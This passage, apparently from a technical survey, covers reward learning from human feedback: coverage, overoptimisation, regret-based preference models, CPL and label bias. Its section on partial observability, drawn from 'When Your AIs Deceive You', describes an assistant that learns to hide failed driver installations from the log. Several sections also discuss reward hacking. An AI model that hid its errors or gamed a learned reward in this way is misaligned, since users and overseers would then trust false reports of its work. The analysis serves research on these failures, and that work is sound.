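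Their hard problem is a chain with one state per step, two actions and deterministic transitions. A label between 0 and $H$ can have noise of order $H$, so $n$ labels aren't enough to detect a difference between two actions that is much smaller than $H/\sqrt n$. Missing such a difference at each of $H$ steps reduces the total reward by $H^2/\sqrt n$. If the noise came from independent errors of size 1 at each step, as Du and colleagues assume for sum feedback, it would only be of order $\sqrt H$, and the same calculation would give $H^{3/2}/\sqrt n$. Part of the loss therefore depends on how noisy a single overall judgement is.

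For comparisons, OPAC replaces the squared error on labels with the logistic loss. This multiplies the leading term of the bound by a constant that depends on the comparison model over returns from 0 to $H$. Ren and Xie treat that model as fixed. The constant can include the exponential factor caused by saturation, so the result doesn't show that a small number of comparisons is enough when trajectories are long.

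*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) had already addressed the broader question for language models that reason in steps. It proves that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from outcome labels takes more data than learning from step labels by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon. Developers have invested heavily in step labels because they assumed that one label on the final outcome is much harder to learn from. The paper suggests that any gap in practice between the two kinds of label probably comes from the algorithms, not from missing information.

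Jia and colleagues also show how to obtain step rewards without labels on steps. If the learner can check outcomes or continue an episode from any point, it can estimate the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is than what some policy would do on average in that state. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step reward. The reason is familiar from potential shaping. For a policy with value function $V$, the advantage is

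$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb E[V(s')] - V(s),$$

which is the true reward reshaped with $V$ as the potential. Planning with $A$ therefore leads to the same best policy, even if the policy that defines it is poor.

Polynomial factors can still matter. A factor of $H$ is modest for the delivery robot but large for an agent that takes thousands of steps. The theorems also cover only the number of trajectories, not the computation needed to find a policy.

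### When every step has to succeed

The positive results assume that the return is a sum. Ren and Xie also study an *all-success* outcome, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The goal is then to maximise the chance that every step succeeds. Many one-bit labels, such as whether a proof is correct, have this form.

A combination lock illustrates the difficulty. At every step, one of two actions is right, and the label is 1 only if all $H$ actions are right. A data policy that chooses each action by a coin toss has a step coverage of 2, but nearly all of its labels are 0. A sequence with one mistake and a sequence with 20 mistakes both get the label 0, so that label gives almost no information about which actions were wrong.

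For problems of this kind, Ren and Xie prove that every learner's worst-case expected shortfall is at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\big).$$

Getting below 1/8 takes more than $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, which is about 260,000 for 20 steps and $3\times10^{14}$ for 50. The transitions are deterministic, so the difficulty comes only from the label. If the labeller instead reported how many of the actions were right, the label would again be a sum over steps, and a modest amount of data would be enough.

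Some outcomes that aren't sums remain learnable. Ren and Xie measure how much the outcome hides with the coefficient

$$\kappa_\mu = \sup_{r\ne r'}\frac{\sum_h\mathbb E_\mu[(r_h-r'_h)^2]}{\mathbb E_\mu[(R(\tau;r)-R(\tau;r'))^2]},$$

where $R(\tau;r)$ is the outcome of trajectory $\tau$ under step rewards $r$. It is large if very different step rewards lead to nearly the same outcomes. A further coefficient measures how much information is lost when the learner plans backwards from the last step. If both are moderate and the outcome can be computed one step at a time, polynomially many trajectories are enough.

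This condition is stricter than it needs to be. Potential shaping can change the step rewards without changing any total, so $\kappa_\mu$ can be infinite even for a plain sum. The theorem for sums doesn't have this problem because the learner doesn't need to identify the individual rewards. Ren and Xie say they haven't characterised which outcomes are learnable.

### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) ask when a reward model's low average error on its data distribution rules out a policy with high regret. They call the combination of low error and high regret *error-regret mismatch*.

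The average error limits the error on any one state-action pair. If a pair makes up a share $D(s,a)$ of the data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on that pair is at most $\varepsilon/D(s,a)$. Over $H$ steps, the estimated return of any policy is then off by at most $H\varepsilon/\min D$, and planning with the model loses at most

$$\frac{2H\varepsilon}{\min_{s,a}D(s,a)}.$$

For the original delivery robot, with its 24 state-action pairs equally common in the data, the loss is at most $192\varepsilon$. An average error below 0.02 keeps this bound under 4, the loss of the next best trajectory, so the robot is guaranteed to take the pavement.

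For a fixed error, however, some data distributions allow a large loss. In the first section, a model that overrated waiting at the second corner by 4 made the robot lose 5 in every episode. If that state-action pair makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, the model's average error is only 0.0004. Fluri and colleagues prove in general that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

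The guarantee becomes weaker as the environment grows. If there are a million harmful behaviours, no two of which share a state-action pair, at least one must make up a millionth of the data or less. A reward model can then badly overrate that behaviour while barely increasing its average error. For a language model, the number of possible harmful responses is far larger than a million.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. Zhu and colleagues interpret this penalty as a form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to behaviour that the data cover. Fluri and colleagues show that even with such a penalty, a reward model that fits the data well can still lead to a poor policy.

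A simple example shows how much the penalty helps. Under the Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $1/\eta$ from the last section, the policy that maximizes the learned reward $\hat R$ minus the penalty produces each response $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta\hat R(y)}$. Suppose the reference policy $\pi_0$ gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the data come from that policy. Suppose also that all other responses are equally good, and that the reward model is correct except that it rates the harmful response above them.

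| $\eta$ | Harmful response overrated by | Average error on the data | Share of harmful responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.015% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.000003 | 77% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.000001 | 99.8% |

The last column assumes that the harmful response would be rated the same as the others if it were not overrated. The penalty works as long as $\eta$ times the overrating stays well below $\log(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$. Beyond that point it fails abruptly, and the average error cannot be used to predict the failure.

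### Over-optimisation in practice

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. During optimisation, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. Zhu and colleagues cite this pattern as the practical counterpart of their theorem on the failure of maximum likelihood.

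Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the initial policy by $D = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and fitted simple curves for the true score. For *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, the curve is

$$R(D) = D(\alpha - \beta D),$$

which peaks at $D = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning the curve is $D(\alpha - \beta\log D)$. The constants depend on the reward model, and larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. A Kullback–Leibler penalty acted much like stopping early in their experiments. It did not improve the true score that a policy reached at a given distance.

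Coverage explains the rise and fall. If one response in a thousand is bad but overrated by the reward model, best-of-10 sampling picks such a response about 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise benefits from choosing among ordinary responses, which the reward model ranks well. With $n = 1{,}000$, it picks a bad one 63 per cent of the time.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n sampling can exploit errors in the reward model when $n$ is large. They also give a pessimistic alternative whose guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows. More computation at inference time therefore need not lead to over-optimisation, but the selection rule has to account for the reward model's uncertainty.

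A reward model learned alongside one agent can also fail when it is reused to train another. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues found such failures when they trained new agents from random starting points. A plausible reason is that labels gathered during the first agent's training cover that agent's behaviour, and a new agent may reach states the first never visited. A high score for the original agent is then weak evidence that the reward model captures the task.

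Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. They show that leaving terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes, usually doesn't produce an unhackable proxy.

### Combining old data with new labels

An obvious remedy for poor coverage is to collect new labels in the right places. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace and Schölkopf, 2024) considers a case in which people can still answer questions but the agent can't act in the real environment. Its algorithm, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from old trajectories and asks people to compare simulated ones. It is optimistic when choosing which trajectories to show and pessimistic about behaviour outside the old data. The number of labels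 it needs depends on how well the old data cover the best policy, because the learned model is unreliable where it has no data.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) starts from $n$ expert demonstrations without rewards or labels. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first imitates the expert and estimates the transitions. It then constructs a ball of policies around the imitating policy. The ball contains the expert's policy with high probability, and its radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Finally, BRIDGE collects comparisons online much as *Dueling RL* does, but runs only policies inside the ball.

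Over $T$ rounds of comparisons, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\log\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}},$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits a state-action pair. With $T = 1{,}000$, the first term is 68 for 10 demonstrations, 26 for 1,000 and 3 for 100,000. A few demonstrations therefore barely improve the bound, and their number has to reach about $T$ before it falls substantially.

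For a fixed $T$, the bound goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. The theory assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy, so with unlimited demonstrations the learner could copy the demonstrator and ignore the comparisons. If the demonstrator is good but not optimal, a small ball may exclude the best policy, and comparisons then can't lead the learner to it.

The ball's radius is also very conservative. For the delivery robot and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the ball excludes no policies until there are tens of thousands of demonstrations, although a person could rule some out after one demonstration of the pavement route. The experiments are more encouraging. In discrete and continuous control tasks, Macuglia and colleagues report lower regret for BRIDGE than for imitation alone or online comparisons alone.

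Old labels may also come from someone who judged poorly. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe a rater by two numbers. The first is the inverse temperature $\beta$, the rater's consistency. The second, $\lambda$, measures how well the rater knows the true reward $\theta$. The rater judges by a personal estimate

$$\vartheta \sim \mathcal N\big(\theta,\ I/\lambda^2\big),$$

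so a small $\lambda$ means large errors.

More labels average out the errors caused by a low $\beta$, but not those caused by a low $\lambda$, which the rater repeats in every answer. The robot's pavement and lawn routes differ in six state-action pairs. With $\lambda = 1$, the rater's estimate of the difference in return has a standard deviation of 2.4 around the true value of 4. About one rater in 20 therefore believes the lawn route is better, and no number of labels from that rater will reveal the error.

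Their algorithm, PSPL, first updates its beliefs about rewards and transitions with $N$ old comparisons. It then collects new comparisons for $K$ episodes, as in Novoseller and colleagues' Dueling Posterior Sampling, and finally returns the best policy for the most probable reward and transitions. The measure of success is *simple regret*, which is how far this final policy falls short of the optimal one.

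The bound on simple regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\,|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|H^3}{K}},\qquad \delta_2 = 2e^{-N(1+q)^2} + e^{-N(1-q)^3/4},$$

up to logarithms, where $q$ is an upper bound on the probability that the rater picks the worse trajectory. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the regret falls exponentially with the number of old labels.

There are two reasons to doubt the exponential improvement. First, under the printed formula, $q$ gets smaller as $\lambda$ falls, so a rater who knows less about the reward leads to a better guarantee. The term containing $\lambda$ probably has the wrong sign, since an error in the rater's estimate should make mistakes more likely. Second, $\delta_2$ contains no measure of coverage, although Agnihotri and colleagues remark that rarely visited state-action pairs weaken the result. If none of the old trajectories takes the pavement,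 no number of labels on them can identify it as the best route.

Exact updates are impractical, so the experiments use an approximation that fits the parameters repeatedly, each time leaving out a random part of the labels and perturbing the prior. In two standard control tasks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, regret was lower when the rater was more consistent, when the rater knew the reward better, and when the old data set was larger. PSPL also had lower regret than two earlier algorithms when it had 1,000 old labels from a highly competent rater ($\beta = 10$, $\lambda = 50$). One of those algorithms started without the old labels, so the comparison with it partly measures the value of those labels.

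Agnihotri and colleagues also applied PSPL to image generation with Pick-a-Pic, a set of more than 500,000 human comparisons of images. PSPL's sample images scored higher than those of Dueling Posterior Sampling, but the scores came from an estimated reward, so the higher scores could be a result of over-optimisation.

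## What happens when people do not judge by the sum of rewards?

Nearly every bound so far assumes that a label depends on a segment only through its return, and that the learner knows the link function. The delivery robot shows why the first assumption is doubtful. Suppose customers compare two clips of the first half of an episode. In one the robot waits at the depot for two steps, and in the other it drives to the second corner. Both clips have a return of 0, so the model predicts that customers are indifferent. But only the robot at the corner can still deliver the parcel in the two remaining steps. Most people who understood the task would prefer the clip that ends at the corner.

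### Judging by shortfall

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$ onwards. If every action has a certain outcome, the segment regret is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[G(\tau) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

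the best return that was possible at the start, minus what the segment earned and what is still possible at its end. The probability of a preference is the sigmoid of the difference:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred to } \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big).$$

For the robot, $V^*$ also depends on the number of steps left. At the start it is 5. The two models give these predictions for the first half of an episode:

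| First two steps | Return | Best return still possible | Segment regret | Preferred to waiting, by return | Preferred to waiting, by segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the depot | 0 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Crosses the lawn | −4 | 5 | 4 | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| Drives to the second corner | 0 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 99.3% |

The models differ most on the lawn example. Someone who adds up rewards sees only the damage, while someone who judges the shortfall also sees that the robot has reached the door in time. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car speeds towards a brick wall and another avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher return, because the scrape reduces the reward and the segment ends before the first car hits the wall.

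When transitions are deterministic and people compare complete episodes that begin in the same state, judging by segment regret gives the same preferences as judging by the sum of rewards. No reward can follow the end of an episode, so $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ is 0, and $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ cancels because it is the same for both episodes. The bounds for comparisons of whole episodes therefore still hold in such tasks if people judge by segment regret. The choice of model matters when people judge parts of an episode, and the results on segment length support using parts for approval labels.

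When transitions are random, Knox and colleagues remove the effect of luck from segment regret. Their general formula sums $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the negative of the optimal advantage, over the steps of the segment. Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. A robot that makes the best choice therefore has no segment regret even if a pedestrian happens to block its way, while a person who buys a lottery ticket has some even if the ticket wins, because buying it lowered their expected return.

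The results for approval labels would also change if people judged by segment regret. Regret is never negative, so the formula for approvals needs a tolerance, such as the 2 in $\sigma(2 - \text{regret})$. In the hard problem of Du and colleagues, whole episodes return 50 or 45, and a learner needs an astronomical number of approvals to tell them apart. If 50 is the best possible return, the segment regrets are 0 and 5. People then approve the two episodes 88 and 5 per cent of the time, so a handful of labels is enough. The exponential lower bound doesn't apply to such a labeller, because its proof assumes that approval depends on the return. However, the labeller has to know that 50 was attainable.

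### What such labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on segment regret identify the set of optimal policies (Theorem 3.1), provided the labels cover all pairs of segments of some fixed length. The theorem requires only that the segment with lower regret is preferred more than half the time, and that segments with equal regret are preferred equally often. It doesn't need the sigmoid or any noise.

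Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the optimal segments win against all others. Together, the optimal segments contain every optimal action in every state, which is all the learner needs.

Under the same conditions, labels based on returns can fail. As discussed for unlimited data, perfect answers don't show when a gamble is worthwhile, and comparisons of equal-length segments hide a constant added to every reward. Knox and colleagues add that if people compare single steps, the return of a segment is just its immediate reward, so the labels contain no information about the discount factor. Segment regret depends on the discount factor at any segment length, because it includes future rewards through $V^*$.

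The theorem makes a strong assumption about the labeller. In the earlier choice between outcome B for certain and an even gamble between A and C, A is worth 1, B 0.1 and C 0. The gamble is the right decision, so a labeller who judges by segment regret must prefer it to B even after watching it end in C. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its outcome, depending on their training and the interface. They suggest using the formula for deterministic transitions for people who judge outcomes, since it includes the start and end positions but does not remove the effect of luck.

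Ignoring luck also causes a problem if the environment changes. In the earlier example of the tossed parcel, a labeller who judges only the decision to toss gives the same answer whether the parcel lands safely or breaks. Unlike comparisons of returns, such labels can't rule out a reward that swaps the values of the two outcomes, so a robot with a better throwing arm could learn the wrong behaviour from them.

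### The test with human labellers

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward is 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each step, depending on the surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions expressed these rewards in dollars. Participants first drove the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Excluding people who misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

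They fitted a single number to each model, the scale of the reward, and measured the average loss on preferences left out of the fit:

| Model | Loss per preference | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, a geometric average. Segment regret is the better model, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Some of this comes from people who answered that the segments were equally good, which both models assign zero probability. A second analysis compared pairs with the same difference in return. People still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

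The effect on behaviour was smaller. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward from each, and computed the best policy for that reward. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the segment-regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, although the segment-regret model usually performed slightly better. In this task, the main benefit of the segment-regret model was that it needed fewer labels.

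For this comparison, Knox and colleagues collected some of the pairs only to help the return model, and without those pairs its policies were worse than random driving. But the evidence is narrow. It comes from one game with deterministic transitions, so it can't show whether people discount luck. The participants also knew the exact rewards, which labellers in a real project would not know.

### The labeller has to know what good behaviour is

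To judge how far behaviour falls short of the best possible, people need some idea of what the best is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, and that this will be less true where people lack expertise. They designed the game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out, and the segment-regret model still fitted better. This result is somewhat reassuring for simple tasks, but less so for judging a long proof or an unfamiliar program.

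Suppose a customer wrongly believes that roadworks block the pavement after the second corner. The customer then thinks the best return is 1, from the lawn route. Crossing the lawn therefore has a segment regret of 0 and driving to the corner has a regret of 1, so the customer prefers the lawn 73 per cent of the time. A robot that takes these answers at face value learns to cross the lawn and loses 4 per episode. A customer who added up rewards would prefer the drive to the corner 98 per cent of the time, whatever they believed about the roadworks.

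Labels based on returns thus leave the planning to the learner, while labels based on segment regret reflect the labeller's own planning, including its mistakes. Labels based on regret are more useful when the labeller plans well and the learner doesn't.

### Learning a policy without a reward model

If labels already contain the labeller's view of the best action, the learner may not need to infer a reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into an algorithm, CPL.

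The derivation changes the objective slightly. The agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a number $\alpha$. The best policy then chooses each action with probability $e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $A^*$ is the optimal advantage for this objective. With $\alpha = 1$, it takes an action with an advantage of −4 about 1.8 per cent of the time. Taking logarithms gives

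$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

The segment-regret model scores a segment by the sum of its advantages. Replacing each advantage with the logarithm of a policy's probability gives a loss that contains no reward, only the policy $\pi$:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)}\log\sigma\left(\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right),$$

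where $\tau^+$ is the preferred segment of a pair, $\tau^-$ is the other and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 1, and the policy gives the two actions in $\tau^+$ probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and those in $\tau^-$ probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The products are 0.72 and 0.10, so the predicted chance of the observed preference is 0.72/0.82, or 88 per cent. Training raises this number by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the others.

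CPL recovers the optimal policy for the modified objective when given unlimited labels that follow the segment-regret model. A constant shift doesn't affect this result, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1. DPO, the method for language models described earlier, is the special case of CPL in which segments are one step long and begin in the same state.

Poor coverage remains a problem because, with few labels, many policies reach the same loss, and some favour actions that no labelled segment contains. To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the sum for $\tau^-$ by a number $\lambda$ below 1. Without this change, the loss is 0.69 whether both sums are −10 or both are −2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses are 5.0 and 1.3, so a policy that keeps to actions in the data has a lower loss.

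They tested CPL on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The main rival, P-IQL, learns a reward from the same labels and then applies offline reinforcement learning. A third method imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones. These are the success rates that Hejna and colleagues report, averaged here over the six tasks:

| Input and labels | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL |
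|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, 2,500 segments, all pairs compared | 51% | 56% | 67% |
| Images, 2,500 segments, all pairs compared | 53% | 61% | 65% |
| Positions, 20,000 segments, one comparison each | 51% | 63% | 68% |
| Images, 20,000 segments, one comparison each | 54% | 65% | 65% |

CPL's advantage is largest when every segment appears in many comparisons, and it disappears with images and sparse labels. CPL is also simpler. On images it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, with less than a quarter of the parameters.

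A program generated the labels in these experiments from an estimate of segment regret, so the results show that CPL works when its model of the labeller is right. Hejna and colleagues also tried 100 or 500 real human preferences on each of four simulated walking and hopping data sets. On one hopping data set, CPL scored 109 and P-IQL scored 89, but on one walking data set, CPL scored 48 and P-IQL scored 72. After seeing these results, they offered the hypothesis that the labels for that walking data set don't follow the segment-regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

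CPL may be especially sensitive when people judge by return instead of regret. If people compare single steps at the depot by return, they are indifferent between waiting and driving along the pavement, since both earn 0. CPL would then make the two actions equally likely, and the robot would often miss its delivery. Assuming returns when people judge by regret is a milder mistake. Segment regret is also a sum over steps, so the learner will fit the optimal advantages as if they were rewards, and planning with advantages leads to the same best policy, as the last section showed. This works only if the fitted reward can vary with the time left where that matters, and if a constant shift can't change the best policy. Getting the same best policy may explain why the return model did well in the delivery game once it had enough labels.

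*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL to learn safe policies from a fixed data set. It avoids a reward model because preferences may not follow returns, and because the reinforcement learning that would come after is computationally difficult.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

A label can be wrong in two ways. *Random error* is scatter around the probability that the learner's model predicts. *Systematic error* is a difference between that probability and the actual probability that people give that label.

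Suppose people should prefer the pavement to another route 73 per cent of the time, but the camera angle makes it look better and they actually prefer it 78 per cent of the time. With 100 labels, the random error in the observed rate is about 4 points. With 10,000 labels it falls to 0.4 points, but the systematic error from the camera angle is still 5 points. The systematic error is larger than the random error beyond about 80 labels.

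Saturation magnifies systematic error too. If the true difference in return is 4 and people choose the better route 93 per cent of the time instead of 98, the estimated difference settles at 2.6. Even carelessness can have this effect. If a person reverses one answer in ten at random, a segment with a return of 5 gets 89 per cent approval instead of the 99.3 per cent the model predicts. The learner then infers a return of 2.1, unless its link function allows for random reversals.

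Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out what systematic error does to regret. In each of $K$ episodes, the learner runs its policy and a fixed reference policy, and $M$ sources each say which trajectory is better. A source can be a person, a reward model or an automatic test. Let $p_k^*$ be the correct probability that the learner's trajectory wins in episode $k$, and $p_k^m$ the probability for source $m$. Each source has a budget for its total deviation:

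$$\sum_{k=1}^K |p_k^m - p_k^*| \le \omega.$$

The deviations can differ between sources and depend on what has happened so far. Showing only the dependence on $K$, $M$ and $\omega$, and leaving out logarithms, Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

and that every algorithm has a regret of at least order $\max\{\sqrt{K/M},\,\omega\}$ on some problem. The first term is random error, which $M$ independent labels per episode reduce by a factor of $\sqrt M$. The second is systematic error, and $M$ does not appear in it. Sources with opposite biases could cancel each other out, but the theorem has to cover sources that all err in the same direction.

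The algorithm does this by giving less weight to episodes where its estimates are uncertain, because a biased label could do the most harm there. Weighting all labels equally can be much worse. An optimistic learner that allows only for random error comes to treat a biased estimate as reliable and may act on it for many episodes. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which this learner's regret is of order $\omega\sqrt K$, up to the maximum of $K$.

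For 10,000 episodes, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Average deviation per label | $\omega$ | One source | 25 sources | Simple pooling, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 10 | 110 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 100 | 200 | 120 | 10,000 |
| 10 points | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,020 | 10,000 |

More sources help until $\omega$ reaches $\sqrt{K/M}$, above which systematic error dominates and adding sources changes little. With a deviation of 0.1 points, 25 sources cut the regret bound by almost three quarters, but with a deviation of 10 points they cut it by only 7 per cent.

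The turning point also comes sooner than the formula suggests. A source with a constant deviation of 1 point has $\omega = K/100$, which reaches $\sqrt K$ after 10,000 episodes even with a single source. From then on, regret grows in proportion to $K$. Shi and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $K$ unless the average deviation goes to zero. There is no reason to expect ordinary human biases to shrink in this way.

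Like the preference regret of Chen and colleagues, their regret counts lost wins rather than lost return, so it can be small even when the loss of return is large, if the reference policy is weak. The bound therefore avoids the exponential factor partly because it applies to an easier quantity.

The learner cannot estimate the bias from the same labels without further assumptions. If we reverse the sign of every reward and also assume that the labeller always prefers the worse option, the predicted answers stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a related theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) on demonstrations. If a learner infers both the reward and the model of the person from the same data, and favours simple explanations, degenerate solutions always remain. The paper also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021)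 in which wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. Outside information about how people judge, such as the experiment by Knox and colleagues, is therefore useful even if the resulting model is imperfect.

### Labellers who see only part of what happened

A labeller may also judge sensibly but lack the facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs graphics drivers on a user's computer. If the installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or redirect it so that it never appears. A user who finds no error message can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failure.

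Suppose a successful installation prints a confirmation and is worth 4, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, a hidden failure is worth −3 because it is harder to repair, and doing nothing is worth 0. A user who finds an empty log believes with 90 per cent confidence that nothing happened, so the log seems worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. The user therefore prefers it to a visible error 85 per cent of the time. A user who knew that the log hid a failure would prefer it only 27 per cent of the time.

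If half of all installations fail, the assistant's policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True expected return | Apparent expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.3 |

Lang and colleagues prove that learning from unlimited comparisons leads to the policy with the highest apparent return when the same states always look the same to the labeller. Here that policy hides errors and loses 0.5 per episode. More labels from users who see the same log only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer, and agreement between those users is not evidence that they are right.

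The incentive would disappear if the user thought that more than two thirds of empty logs concealed a failure. Once the assistant hides every error, all empty logs conceal one, but a user who doesn't know the policy cannot learn this from the logs. If the user knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true expected returns would be equal, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

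They distinguish two kinds of failure. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes people overestimate its behaviour more than the best policy would, as with the hidden errors. In *overjustification*, the policy accepts a lower true return so that people underestimate its behaviour less. For example, if successful installations also left an empty log, the assistant could gain by printing long reports that the user would rather not have. Whenever the policy with the highest apparent return is not truly optimal, it shows at least one of the two failures (Theorem 4.5). "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the labeller and doesn't imply intent.

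Modelling what the user believes may not solve this problem, even if the model is correct. In the example, the user sees an empty log as a 90 to 10 mixture of inaction and hidden failure, so the learner would treat −0.3 as the average value of that mixture. But one average doesn't determine two values. Inaction could be worth 0 and a hidden failure −3, or inaction could be worth −1 and a hidden failure 6. Both rewards fit unlimited labels perfectly, but under the second, hiding errors is the best policy.

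Lang and colleagues prove in general that comparisons determine the returns up to a constant and any change that leaves all the labeller's averages the same (Theorem 5.2). They call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*. It can be large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret, but in some cases it vanishes. For example, suppose that after an unusually long wait, the user considers a hidden failure as likely as inaction, and the labels show an average value of −1.5 there. The learner then has two equations for its two unknowns, and the only solution is the true one, 0 and −3.

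In the proof-of-concept experiments, explicitly modelling the labeller's partial view could improve the learned behaviour. The approach still assumes that the labeller's beliefs are known, but in practice the learner would have to estimate them. In this example, showing the user the full log would remove the problem without such a model, though a person may not be able to check a log with thousands of lines.

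## How do the results bear on the training of language models and agents?

The usual method for training language models on human preferences goes back to experiments with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one-to-two-second video clips and asked which was better. A neural network learned from the answers to predict rewards, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on those predictions. These steps ran in a loop, so new clips came from the agent's latest behaviour.

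People gave 700 labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took between 30 minutes and five hours. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. Results were weaker in the seven Atari games. In Qbert, the agent never learned to pass the first level from human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also worked when nobody had written a reward, as when a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that people made in less than an hour. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

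### Which steps the theory covers

The reward network minimised the Bradley-Terry loss, with its output in place of a linear score. Christiano and colleagues modified the link function slightly by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so no answer has a probability below 5 per cent. If the network rates one clip 10 higher than another and a person picks the lower-rated one, the plain sigmoid gives a loss of 10, while the modified one gives a loss of 3. A mistaken answer therefore distorts the fit much less.

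Comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal a constant added to every reward, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero. They also removed episode endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, such as falling over, because these reveal information about the task. Without such endings, the agent can't gain by ending an episode early, even if the constant is wrong.

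The theory of coverage also explains why the reward they learned captured only part of the task when all the labels came from the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Clips of a beginner don't show what a better player does, and labels on the agent's later behaviour supplied that missing information.

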